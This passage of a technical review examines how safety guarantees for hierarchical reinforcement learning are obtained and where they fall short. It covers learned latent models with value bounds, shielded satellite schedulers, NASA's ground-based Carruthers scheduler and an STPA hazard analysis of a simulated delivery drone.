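Even a simple room has too many states for exact calculation. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, one robot and one obstacle can occupy 160,000 combinations of positions, and a room seen through a camera has far more states. Delgrange and colleagues replace each room with a latent model, a Markov decision process with far fewer states. Training determines what these latent states represent. Their experiments used 8,192 latent states for a grid world and 16,384 for a video game. A neural network called the embedding function assigns every real state to a latent state, and the policy chooses its action based on the latent state alone. A program can then calculate exactly how well the policy performs in the latent model.

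Earlier methods obtained such a model by distillation. They first trained a large policy in the usual way, then trained a latent model and a simpler policy to imitate its behaviour. Delgrange and colleagues skip the imitation step by training the latent model and the policy together:

1. The embedding function converts the current state to a latent state, and the policy picks an action, with some random exploration.
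2. The program stores what happened: the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
3. It draws a batch of stored transitions and adjusts the embedding function and the latent model so that the model predicts them better.
4. It draws further transitions and improves the policy with DQN, a standard algorithm that trains a network to estimate the long-run reward of each action.

The loop repeats these steps, so the policy that the planner eventually uses is the same one that the latent model describes.

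### From the model's error to a bound on its value

Delgrange and colleagues measure the latent model's error by its transition loss, L. For a given state and action, the real room produces one distribution over next latent states and the latent model predicts another. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. If the robot reaches latent state A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, while the model predicts 50 per cent for each, the distance is 0.2. L is the average of this distance over the states the policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them.

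The planner needs to know how far this error can distort a policy's value. Value here means a discounted probability of success: a run that leaves through the right door after k steps counts as γᵏ, and a failed run counts as zero. Let G be the average gap between the value in the real room and the value in the latent model. Looking one step ahead, the two values can differ for two reasons. The model may predict the wrong next state, which adds at most L on average, or the values may already differ at the next state, which adds G on average. Both contributions are one step away, so γ discounts them:

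G ≤ γ(L + G), which gives G ≤ γL / (1−γ)

G is an average over all steps, but the planner needs the value at the start of a run. If runs last N steps on average, starts make up only 1/N of the steps, so the gap there could be N times the average. After a small adjustment for the step that resets the simulator, the bound becomes

gap at the start ≤ N·L / (1−γ)

Nobody can compute L directly, because the room's transition probabilities are unknown. Delgrange and colleagues estimate it from samples, so the resulting bound is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It holds up to an error of at most ε ("approximately") with probability at least 1−δ ("probably"), where δ limits the chance that the sample was misleading.

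To estimate the loss, the tester runs the policy in the simulator and looks up, for each transition, the probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that actually came next. The estimated loss is 1 minus the average of these probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) transitions is enough, which comes to 14,979 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The inequality assumes independent samples, but successive steps of one run are not independent, so the tester needs a sampling method that corrects for this.

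Apart from sampling error, this estimate is never too low, but it can be much too high in a room with a lot of randomness. Suppose an obstacle moves left or right with equal probability and the latent model predicts exactly that. The true loss is zero, but the estimated loss is 0.5 because the model gave a probability of 0.5 to whichever move occurs.

The estimated losses in the experiments ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 in the grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 in the video game. The discount factor was 0.99, so even the lowest loss only limits G to about 32. Values lie between 0 and 1, so they can never differ by more than 1, and the bound rules nothing out. Limiting G to 0.05 would require a loss of about 0.0005, more than 600 times smaller than the lowest reported. The estimate could fall that low only if the model predicted almost every next latent state with near certainty, which is hard when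 adversaries move at random. The theorem is valid, but in these experiments the evidence for the latent models is how well their predictions matched observed results.

### How the rooms enter the planner

The planner uses a much smaller decision process, in which each state records the system's current room and the door through which it entered. A three-by-three block of rooms with a door between every pair of neighbours has 12 doors, each leading into two rooms, so this process has 24 such states, plus one for failure. Each action chooses an exit. The probability of reaching the next room is the chosen policy's value, averaged over the states in which the system may enter the current room through its entry door. Otherwise, the action leads to failure. Delgrange and colleagues calculate these values in the latent models and solve the small process with standard methods.

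The planner has to remember the entry door because the best exit can depend on it. For example, the policy for leaving on the right might lead the robot into a hazard when it enters from the left, yet work well when it enters from below. Delgrange and colleagues prove that an optimal planner needs no other memory.

Using discounted values as probabilities simplifies the arithmetic. If the system crosses two rooms in three steps each, the values γ³ and γ³ multiply to γ⁶, the correct discount for six steps. However, discounting also makes the planner trade safety for speed. A policy that always succeeds in 100 steps has a value of 0.37, while one that succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, but in 30 steps, has a value of 0.44, so the planner would choose the second. Neary and colleagues' planner multiplied undiscounted success rates, so it would have chosen the first. Raising γ to 0.99995 would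 nearly remove the preference for speed on a mission of 1,000 steps, but it would also make the bound on the value about 200 times looser.

The labyrinth theorem needs a success rate that holds from every entry condition, while Delgrange and colleagues use an average weighted by how often the system arrives in each entry state. With the correct weighting, this average would reveal a bad handover that tests from random entry conditions could miss. To learn the weighting, they ran the room policies in random order through the whole environment, recorded 25,600 samples and trained another neural network on them.

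This approach is exact only if the distribution of entry states depends on the entry door alone, not on the previous policy's speed or the route taken before that.

Training creates another mismatch, because the simulator places the robot at entry positions chosen uniformly, while in operation the robot arrives from particular rooms. A loss measured under one distribution may not apply under the other. A further theorem connects them:

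gap for the whole mission ≤ N·(Lₑ + K·L) / (1−γ)

N is now the average length of a whole mission, L is the average loss over the rooms, Lₑ is the error of the learned entry distributions, and K is a constant that allows for the mismatch. If training covered every state that the system reaches in operation, as the theorem requires, driving both losses to zero in separately trained rooms also makes the model of the whole mission correct. But K can be very large. When training and operation share the same possible entry states, the proof bounds one factor of K by the largest ratio between the two entry probabilities, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.01 and 1,000 states, this bound is already about 21,000.

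### Predicted and observed success

Each room in the grid world has 20 by 20 cells. Some adversaries patrol along the walls, others chase the agent or wander at random, and all of them can move between rooms. The agent loses a life if it touches one. The second environment uses ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom, and has eight different rooms. The agent receives a 60 by 45 pixel image and its own speed, heading and health, and it can shoot the enemies that pursue it.

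Delgrange and colleagues trained only four policies per environment, one for each exit direction, and used them in every room. They trained the grid policies with 9 rooms, then reused them and their latent models in grids of up to 49 rooms without retraining. In ViZDoom, they increased the initial number of adversaries from 8 to 20.

| Environment | Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Observed success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
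|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 9 | 1 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid world | 9 | 3 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid world | 25 | 3 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid world | 25 | 5 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid world | 49 | 7 | 47 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| ViZDoom | 8 | – | 8 | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| ViZDoom | 8 | – | 14 | 0.78 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| ViZDoom | 8 | – | 20 | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

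The last two columns give discounted values and should agree. In ViZDoom, where the model is learned from images, the error is less than 4 per cent with 8 or 14 adversaries and about 26 per cent with 20.

The grid-world predictions were much worse. With 9 rooms and three lives, the predicted value was 0.434, which was 43 times the observed one. A controller would get 0.434 by succeeding every time after 83 steps, but the reported averages imply that successful runs took a mean of more than 400 steps. The success rate is undiscounted, so it is the wrong figure to compare these predictions with. The paper nevertheless calls them consistent with the results because they lie between the success rate and the observed value.

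Estimated losses averaged 0.41 in ViZDoom and 0.56 in the grid world, and predictions were more accurate in ViZDoom, as the theory would suggest. But the difference in losses is modest compared with the difference in accuracy, and two environments are too few to establish a pattern.

The only baseline was a monolithic policy trained with an improved version of DQN in the grid world with 9 rooms. It had three lives, a time limit five times that of the room policies, and extra rewards for getting closer to the goal. It learned to avoid adversaries but struggled to reach the goal. As in the labyrinth, only the divided system had the map. Delgrange and colleagues did not compare their planner with a simple rule such as "take the shortest route", so it is unclear how much the computed values improved the choice of doors. A planner only needs to rank the doors correctly, which may be possible even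 when every value is far too high.

### Assumptions that a real mission would break

The assumption of a known map is the easiest to satisfy, since a warehouse operator knows where the doors are. If a door closes and someone updates the map, the planner can find a new route in a process with a few dozen states, without retraining any policy. But the planner may keep choosing a closed door if nobody reports the closure.

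It is harder to guarantee that the environment stays fixed. Like the labyrinth's success rates, the bound holds only for the simulator, and it no longer applies if a forklift driver behaves differently from the simulated ones. Collecting new samples on the real robot would be slow, because by the paper's formula, estimating the bound on G to within 0.05 takes about 5.9 million transitions, or around 163 hours at 10 decisions a second. Delgrange and colleagues also point out that a safety filter, or shield, that overrides a trained policy changes its behaviour, so the guarantees for the original policy may no longer hold.

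For a drone, the assumption about entry states would probably fail first, because remaining battery, damage and weather all carry over from one subtask to the next, and the door alone does not determine them. The grid world already had this problem, because lives lost in one room would still be missing in the next. A designer could add the battery level to the planner's states, but each addition multiplies the number of states.

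The theory also requires that the embedding function never map a hazardous state and a harmless one to the same latent state, or an exit state and a non-exit state. In a simulator, the program can check the true state to tell these apart, but a real robot has to detect hazards and exits, which is the same problem as detecting the labyrinth's exit conditions.

### Abstract models that a system can carry out

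Delgrange and colleagues ask whether the model predicts the results of fixed policies. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) instead start from an abstract model and ask whether any policies can do what it describes.

Their abstraction maps real states to a finite set of blocks, such as rooms, and defines a decision process over those blocks. It is realizable if every transition in the abstract process has a counterpart in the real one. For example, if an abstract action leads from block 1 to block 3 with high probability, there must be an option that starts in block 1, ends as soon as it leaves the block, and arrives in block 3 with high probability and in few steps. Speed matters because the values are discounted. An option that always arrived but took 500 steps would not match an abstract transition that stands for a quick crossing.

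The probability of reaching block 3 may depend on where the system entered block 1. Cipollone and colleagues therefore use a second-order decision process, in which the next block depends on both the previous and current blocks. Delgrange and colleagues' planner similarly records the entry door. Neither method records anything further back, which keeps the abstract process small.

A policy is near-optimal, or ε-optimal, if its value is within ε of the best achievable value. As their main result, Cipollone and colleagues prove that a policy for a realizable abstraction can be translated into a near-optimal policy for the real process by combining options, one for each pair of previous and current blocks. The system can learn each option separately by maximising the reward while keeping certain other quantities, such as the discounted chance of reaching a given block, above set limits. Existing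 reinforcement learning algorithms can solve such constrained problems.

The paper also presents RARL, an algorithm that learns the options from experience while correcting the abstract process. RARL has a PAC guarantee that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially, and it tolerates an abstraction that is only approximately realizable or whose rewards are too optimistic. The real process may have infinitely many states, as a rolling ball does.

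RARL needs the abstraction as an input, and it cannot change the mapping from states to blocks. If the designer puts two very different situations into one block, such as being in a corridor with a full battery and being there with an almost empty battery, RARL can revise the abstract process but cannot split the block.

Near-optimality also doesn't guarantee that a policy meets a mission requirement. If the best possible policy completes a mission 60 per cent of the time, a policy that completes it 58 per cent of the time is near-optimal, but a customer who needs 95 per cent should reject both.

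## Satellite tasking with a safety filter on the learned scheduler

Hanspeter Schaub's group at the University of Colorado Boulder uses a learned scheduler to pick a simulated Earth-observing satellite's next activity, which conventional flight control then carries out. This reverses the arrangement in the labyrinth and the warehouse, where a planner chose among learned subtask policies. A shield between the scheduler and flight control replaces any choice with too high a risk of running down the battery or overspeeding the wheels that turn the satellite.

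In *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites* (2025), Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained a scheduler on three-orbit missions and then ran it for 90 orbits, or about six days. More than 99.6 per cent of the satellites survived with a shield, compared with 49.8 per cent without one. If the unshielded satellites failed at a steady rate, about 97.7 per cent of them would have survived the first three orbits, so a test as long as the training missions would have made the unshielded scheduler look fairly safe.

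### What the scheduler decides

The scheduler has 35 possible actions: charging the battery, sending data to the ground, unloading momentum, or photographing one of the next 32 targets. The satellite turns by changing the speed of its reaction wheels, which are flywheels inside the spacecraft. Outside forces gradually make the wheels spin faster, so the satellite has to unload momentum by firing thrusters to slow them down.

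The scheduler earns a reward only for photographs, equal to the target's priority, so it has to learn that charging now makes later photographs possible. Charging achieves nothing without sunlight, and neither does trying to send data without a ground station within reach. When the storage is full, the satellite cannot keep new images until it has sent some down. An empty battery or a wheel above its maximum speed ends the mission.

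Photographing and sending data can take up to five minutes, while charging and unloading momentum run for a minute at a time. The scheduler therefore chooses among actions of different lengths, like an upper-level policy choosing among options. Stephenson, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, in *Learning Policies for Autonomous Earth-Observing Satellite Scheduling over Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, adopted this design because fixed decision intervals had limited the performance of earlier learned schedulers.

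Satellite operators usually compute a plan on the ground and upload it as a fixed list of commands. Cheval and Schaub, in *Autonomous Strip Imaging Task Scheduling in Super-Agile Satellites Using Reinforcement Learning*, name Planet and Spire as companies that use mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method for problems that combine yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities. A fixed plan can fail if the satellite's state differs from the forecast, and new requests may require operators to recompute it. A trained network can choose the next action in milliseconds from the satellite's actual state.

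### Building the shield

Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, developed the shields that the 2025 study tested. They start with a safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It adds operators such as "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "next" (X) to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Their rule is

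G ¬(battery below 20% ∨ wheel speed above 80% of maximum)

Reed and colleagues write the satellite's task as a formula in the same language. One task is to take at least five photographs, alternating between two imaging modes. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks how much of the task the satellite has completed, and training rewards each step forward. When they rewarded only the completed sequence, 38.9 per cent of the runs ended with the loss of the spacecraft, compared with 1.4 per cent when they also rewarded the intermediate steps.

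To compute which choices are safe, they replace the full spacecraft, which can have thousands of variables, with a safety model that has only three: the battery charge, the wheel speed and the rate at which the satellite is turning. They divide the ranges of these variables into 100 states. For each state and each of four modes, they run 10,000 simulations with random orientations and other conditions, or four million in total. The fraction that end in each state gives the model's transition probabilities.

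A smaller example shows how a shield uses these probabilities. Suppose the model contains only the battery, the rule is never to fall below 20 per cent, and the simulations give these chances for a single decision:

| Battery now | Choice | Ends at 60–100% | Ends at 40–60% | Ends at 20–40% | Ends below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | Photograph | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 40–60% | Charge | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0 |
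| 20–40% | Photograph | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 20–40% | Charge | 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The simplest design, the one-step shield, permits a choice if its chance of breaking the rule at the next step is below a threshold, here 0.05. Between 40 and 60 per cent, it permits both choices. Between 20 and 40 per cent, both are too risky, so the shield falls back on charging, the less dangerous one.

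The two-step shield accounts for later risks by treating any state without a permitted choice as unsafe, recalculating the risks and repeating until nothing changes. The 20–40 per cent band now counts as unsafe. Photographing from the band above has a 0.20 chance of leading there, so the shield blocks it. Charging has only a 0.04 chance of doing so and remains available. If the scheduler selects a photograph with the battery at 50 per cent, the satellite charges instead.

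The Q-optimal shield calculates the risk over a longer period, assuming the satellite makes the safest choices afterwards. Over two decisions, photographing from the 40–60 per cent band and then making the safest choice breaks the rule with probability 0.20 × 0.08 = 0.016, so this shield permits the photograph. Traditional shields permit only choices that carry no risk, and under that standard the satellite in Reed and colleagues' model never had a permitted action.

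Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub also tested a shield that experts had written by hand. In sunlight, it forces the satellite to charge when the battery is below

0.25 + length of the next eclipse − time until it starts

with both times measured in orbits. If the next eclipse lasts 0.35 of an orbit and starts in 0.1 of an orbit, the threshold is 0.50. The rule also unloads momentum when a wheel exceeds 70 per cent of its maximum speed, unless the battery needs charging first. Every shield in the study checks the satellite once a minute and can interrupt an activity already under way, which reduces the risk of an upper level waiting too long for a subtask to finish.

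### Violations and rewards

Reed and colleagues tested the five-photograph task in 1,000 simulated missions, each with 90 decisions over three orbits. The results below are for the two-step shield; the other two shields gave similar figures.

| Training goal | Shield in training | Shield in use | Task completed | Safety rule broken | Spacecraft lost | Interventions per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
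| Task only | No | No | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% | – |
| Task and safety rule | No | No | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% | – |
| Task only | No | Yes | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0 | 13.2 |
| Task and safety rule | No | Yes | 86.2% | 0.9% | 0 | 3.9 |
| Task only | Yes | Yes | 61.6% | 1.0% | 0 | 41.4 |
| Task and safety rule | Yes | Yes | 72.6% | 1.2% | 0 | 47.1 |

Adding the safety rule to the training goal prevented most of the violations without a shield and reduced task completion by less than two percentage points. Adding a shield afterwards eliminated the spacecraft losses and reduced completion by about five more points. Reed and colleagues recommend using both.

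The 90-orbit tests confirm that a shield works best with a scheduler it rarely has to override. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained one scheduler with an almost unlimited battery and wheels that could spin ten times faster, so it never learned to charge or unload momentum. Unshielded, it survived an average of 2.4 orbits. The computed shields kept nearly all of its satellites alive but had to override about 37 per cent of its actions, compared with about 6 per cent for the ordinary scheduler. With a shield, the scheduler trained without these limits earned the highest total reward when there were few targets, but it fell behind when there were many because the shield sometimes forced it to charge while passing over a cluster of them.

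For the ordinary scheduler, shields lowered the reward per orbit but raised the total because the satellites survived longer. Unshielded satellites that happened to survive all 90 orbits collected about as much reward as the shielded ones. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub conclude from this that a shield reduces performance only slightly over a long mission.

Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's percentages imply about 600 runs for each pairing of scheduler and shield. The one-step shield had no failures with any scheduler. By the formula for failure-free runs, 600 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 0.5 per cent per 90 orbits at 95 per cent confidence. A year contains about 62 such 90-orbit periods, so a satellite with a 0.5 per cent failure rate per period would have about a 27 per cent chance of failing within a year. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub acknowledge that 90 orbits fall far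 short of a typical mission.

The hand-written shield intervened much less often than the computed ones, on about 1.5 per cent of the ordinary scheduler's actions. Across all three schedulers it failed about five times in 1,800 runs, while each computed shield failed at most twice. This fits the expectation that a hand-written rule misses some unusual cases, but there were too few failures to be sure.

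### How far the guarantee reaches

The threshold of 0.05 applies to each decision. A scheduler that took a 5 per cent risk at all 90 decisions would complete only 1 per cent of missions without a violation. The Q-optimal shield does not solve this, because its risk estimate is based on the scheduler making the safest choice at every later decision, when it can in fact take another permitted risk at the next one. The measured violation rates, about 1 per cent or less, are far below what the formal guarantee allows, but they are evidence from simulated missions, like the success rates in the labyrinth.

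As Reed and colleagues point out, the guarantee also applies to the safety model rather than to the spacecraft. Each transition probability in the model averages over all the conditions that share a state. In the battery example, charging from the 20–40 per cent band carried a risk of 0.08. Suppose 40 per cent of those simulations were run in the Earth's shadow, where the panels produce nothing, and all the violations occurred there. The risk of choosing "charge" would then be 0.20 in shadow and zero in sunlight. The real safety model has the same weakness, since it leaves out sunlight even though the scheduler receives a sunlight indicator. More simulations would not help, because the sampling error is already only about 0.004 for a probability of 0.05 with 10,000 runs.

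Reed and colleagues reply that their model is conservative. For instance, it records the overall wheel speed but not its direction, so the shield has to allow for unfavourable orientations. The low violation rates and the near-identical performance of three shields with different guarantees support their reply. But a model that overestimates the risk from the wheels can still underestimate the risk of a low battery in shadow.

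The schedulers' training, the shields' transition probabilities and the tests all came from the same simulator, Basilisk. If Basilisk simulated battery drain as slower than it really is, the scheduler would charge too seldom, the shield would allow it, and the tests would miss the problem. The 90-orbit simulations also gave the scheduler perfect readings of the satellite's state, so they did not test what happens when a battery gauge is wrong.

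Real satellites also change with age. Mantovani and Schaub (2026) studied satellites whose batteries and solar panels had degraded by different amounts. Training the scheduler on varied and degraded conditions reduced failures by 63 per cent and raised the median reward by 2.8 per cent. A shield computed for a new battery would still need recalculating as the battery aged.

A scheduler can obey the safety rule and still fail to complete the mission, like the drone that hovers safely without delivering its parcel. In the best shielded combination, about 14 per cent of missions did not finish the task.

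### Training with the shield switched on

When Reed and colleagues trained schedulers with a shield, the shield rejected more than half of the schedulers' choices. Training did not penalize rejected choices, so a scheduler could keep selecting photography tasks while the shield protected the battery. This reduced task completion. A developer who later removed or loosened the shield would also be relying on a scheduler that had never had to manage its own resources.

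One remedy is to train the scheduler without a shield and add the shield for use, as the 2025 study did. Another is to penalize the scheduler for each intervention during training. In August 2026, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub reported in *Safety and Performance Considerations in Shielded Autonomous Spacecraft Tasking* that replacing unsafe actions during training, and penalizing the scheduler each time, led to higher total reward and less interference in testing. The earlier problem therefore seems to come more from unpenalized interventions than from training with a shield.

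A third approach is action masking, which removes unsafe actions before the scheduler chooses. Training then credits the scheduler only with actions that the satellite carries out. A mask needs a sensible fallback for states in which no action is safe. In AVS Lab's *Shielded training with action masking and action replacement*, a programming guide from Schaub's group, the example code permits every action when the list of safe actions is empty, which would leave the satellite unprotected in those states.

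### A learned scheduler in daily use

NASA already uses a learned scheduler for one mission, the Carruthers Geocorona Observatory, but the scheduler runs on the ground. The observatory launched in September 2025 to study the outermost part of Earth's atmosphere. In *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory*, Zhang, Craig and Waldrop (2026) report that their scheduler had been the mission's default for the six months since launch.

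The scheduler has to fit observations of calibration stars around the daily imaging of the Earth. The team needs these stars to measure how the camera's sensitivity changes. Over a two-month period, 321 are available, more than the telescope has time to observe. Planning every exposure separately would take about 4,300 decisions, so Zhang and colleagues group exposures into activity blocks, which are fixed sequences written by scientists or generated by a conventional program. The blocks serve as subtasks, and choosing among them takes about 900 decisions.

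Before each decision, a mask removes the blocks that would break a limit on power or heat, or overlap with a period reserved for communications or manoeuvres. It typically removes about 90 per cent of the blocks. One limit requires at least eight continuous hours in every 24 with the solar panels turned far enough towards the Sun to recharge the battery. The program has the planned pointing and timing, so it can check such limits directly and does not need a shield's estimated probabilities.

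When the training reward consisted only of penalties, the scheduler learned to choose a 30-second "do nothing" action repeatedly, which postponed the penalties. Zhang and colleagues switched to rewarding improvements in the calibration and added a small penalty for doing nothing.

After about five hours of training, the program generates 50 complete schedules and keeps the best one that satisfies all the constraints. About 99 per cent of schedules satisfy them, and the rest omit a required observation but stay within the power and heat limits because of the mask. The mission operations team and the science team independently check the chosen schedule before upload. The blocks make this easier, because the teams can approve the library of blocks once and then check only how a schedule arranges them.

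With this procedure, the teams only have to show that each finished schedule obeys the rules. They avoid the hardest verification problem, which is showing that the network behaves acceptably in every state it might encounter. Retraining also does not invalidate earlier evidence, because the teams check every new schedule separately. In a readiness test before launch, the organisers moved a spacecraft manoeuvre by three days and gave the science team 12 hours to respond. The team changed the mask, retrained the scheduler and had a valid schedule in about six hours.

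The schedules were also better than those from three simpler methods. Over two months, the estimated calibration error was 25 per cent lower than with the best of the three, and the telescope spent 31 per cent of its time on stars, compared with 36 or 37 per cent. Over one month, the error was only 4 per cent lower.

The checks depend on power and heat limits from models that engineers built before launch, so an error in those models could get past both the mask and the review. A schedule uploaded from the ground also cannot respond to events on board before the next upload, which is the main reason for wanting a scheduler on the satellite.

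*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Framework for Stochastic Spaceflight Campaign Design*, by Takubo, Chen and Ho (2021), applies a similar division to decisions made years before a flight. A learning algorithm sets the size of the vehicle and how much equipment each mission delivers to the Moon for making supplies from local resources. An optimiser then plans the transport for each mission and returns its cost, which the algorithm uses to improve its choices. The aim is to minimise the total mass launched into low Earth orbit despite uncertainty about how well the lunar equipment will perform. The optimiser sizes the vehicle together with the first mission, so the design is certain to work for that mission and for later ones whose demands are no greater. A satellite scheduler's bad choice can drain a battery within hours, whereas a bad choice in this study appears as a high cost in a plan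 that engineers can reject before they build anything.

### Learned software in orbit

Learned controllers have flown, but at the lower level. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained in simulation that controlled a satellite's orientation in orbit. *US Air Force demonstrates AI control of satellite in orbit* (Kuper) reports that the US Air Force Research Laboratory has flown another learned controller. Both point the satellite, a job that conventional software does in Schaub's simulations.

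A test in August 2026 came closer to mission management. In *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026), SatNews reported the companies' announcement that Hivemind, autonomy software from the defence firm Shield AI, had operated in space for the first time. This is not evidence that Hivemind used a learned scheduler, since autonomy software can also choose tasks with a planner or hand-written rules.

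No published flight appears to have used an on-board learned scheduler to control a satellite's activities. IAF's *Autonomous Spacecraft Scheduling Yielding Scalable and Safe Earth and Space Object Imaging* (2026), the abstract for a lecture scheduled for 7 October, still presents shielded scheduling as research. The Carruthers scheduler has the best operational record, and people check each of its schedules before the spacecraft carries it out. An on-board scheduler would act without that review, so the shield and the simulations behind it would have to provide assurance.

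## Hazard analysis of a delivery drone, phase by phase

A shield blocks only the failures its designers anticipated. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, is a systematic way to look for dangers before a system is in use. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to learned policies and tries it on a simulated delivery drone. A single neural network flies the drone's whole mission, with no upper level and no subtask policies. The hierarchy exists only in the analysis, where analysts divide the flight into phases and examine how the network behaves in each.

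### The steps of the analysis

Older methods of hazard analysis estimate how often each component fails and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that this misses accidents in which no component has failed. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a probe lost in 1999. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect the ground, but they produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements didn't include it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

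STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem. Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the method into five steps. The examples below come from Leveson and Thomas, mostly from their analysis of an aircraft's automatic brakes.

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment, such as an aircraft leaving the runway.
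2. Draw the control structure, which records who or what controls each process, with which commands and what feedback. Pilots arm the automatic brakes, a controller applies them, and sensors measure the speed of the wheels.
3. Examine how each command could cause a hazard. It may be missing (no braking after landing), present when it should not be (braking during take-off), badly timed (braking too late after touchdown) or of the wrong duration (braking that stops while the aircraft is still moving fast).
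4. Work out why each of these unsafe control actions might occur, and why a correct command might have no effect. The resulting explanations are the loss scenarios.
5. Turn the findings into safety requirements.

The handbook has only the first four steps and derives requirements along the way. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) still presents four. Either version of the analysis shows what could go wrong in the worst case, but estimating how often it will go wrong requires tests.

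### A policy trained whole and tested in parts

RL-STPA departs from the standard method at the second step. In conventional flight software, separate modules handle navigation, obstacle avoidance and motor control, and analysts can diagram the commands that pass between them. A network trained end to end has no such modules, so Senczyszyn and colleagues replace the control structure with a list of mission phases and test the network separately in each. They suggest finding the phases by dividing the mission by time, grouping states in which the network's internal activity is similar, or asking experts.

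The drone's developers trained one network on the whole mission with a single reward, instead of training a separate policy for each phase as in the labyrinth. They argue that this is necessary because it lets the network discover strategies that balance several objectives. For example, it might learn to pass a tree on the side that makes the landing easier. A single total reward hides how well the network handles each part of the task, so they test it by phase. The argument for whole-mission training is plausible, but they do not compare their drone with one that has a policy for each phase, and the labyrinth's comparison was unfair to the monolithic policy.

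Testing by phase also assumes that each part acts the same alone as it does in the whole. STPA was supposed to avoid this assumption, and Leveson and Thomas warn that analysing parts separately works only if it is true. A network without memory acts the same way in a given state whether a test began there or the mission led there, but the states that occur in a mission may differ from those in the tests.

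Replacing the control structure also leaves people out of the analysis. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, concentrates on the interactions among the aircraft and the organisations around it. The drone study ends by recommending a wind limit, and a control structure would show who checks the wind before launch and who can cancel the flight.

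### Losses, hazards and unsafe actions

The simulated drone resembles the Crazyflie 2.0, a small research quadcopter, and carries a laser rangefinder, satellite navigation and motion sensors. It has to take off from a pad, cross open air, fly through a forest and deliver a parcel within 0.5 metres of a target. It may fly no faster than 15 metres per second and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles.

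Senczyszyn and colleagues list four losses: death or injury, damage to property, damage to the drone, and mission failure. Their three hazards are coming closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. They set two constraints, both on separation. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it comes closer, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision.

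The hazard analysis divides the drone's mission into three phases, identified by examining successful missions: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results cover only obstacle avoidance, where the analysis found four unsafe control actions.

| Type of error in STPA | Unsafe action of the drone | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Does not avoid an obstacle in its path | Too close to an obstacle |
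| Present when it should not be | Swerves when there is no obstacle | Excessive manoeuvre |
| Badly timed | Starts to avoid the obstacle too late | Too close to an obstacle |
| Wrong duration | Does not turn away strongly enough | Too close to an obstacle |

The last action is about strength, not duration. Leveson and Thomas classify insufficient braking as a command that is present but unsafe, and a weak turn belongs in the same category. The table therefore omits a drone that stops avoiding obstacles too soon, such as after passing the first of several trees.

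The network also has no command called "avoid the obstacle", so analysts must infer from the flight path what the drone was doing, and a turn that starts too late can look much like one that is too weak. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to turns of the wrong strength, but they acknowledge that they can find only correlations between conditions and failures, not true causes.

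### Twenty runs in each condition

They trained the network for 20 million steps with PPO, the algorithm used in the labyrinth. To test obstacle avoidance, they started the drone at a fixed distance from a tree and placed the target on the other side. They then varied the wind and the number of trees.

| Condition | Success rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% | 86% |
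| One tree, wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% | 86% |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% | 78% |
| One tree, wind of 9 m/s | 55% | 35% |
| One tree, wind of 18 m/s | 40% | 22% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% | 72% |

The lower bounds are not in the paper. They assume 20 runs per condition, a number that Senczyszyn and colleagues state for three of the conditions and that fits the other percentages. For 20 successes in 20, the exact binomial bound p satisfies

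p²⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.861

For 19 successes in 20, the probability of at least 19 successes must equal 5 per cent:

p²⁰ + 20p¹⁹(1−p) = 0.05, which gives p = 0.784

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, gives a lower bound of 83.2 per cent for 20 successes in 20 trials. The figure differs because the survey uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5 per cent risk on the low side.

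The drop from 19 successes at 4.5 metres per second to 11 at 9 metres per second is almost certainly real, even with so few runs. If the stronger wind made no difference, a drop at least that large would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000. The further drop from 11 successes to 8 could easily be noise, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time.

### Whether the drone is safe up to 4.5 metres per second

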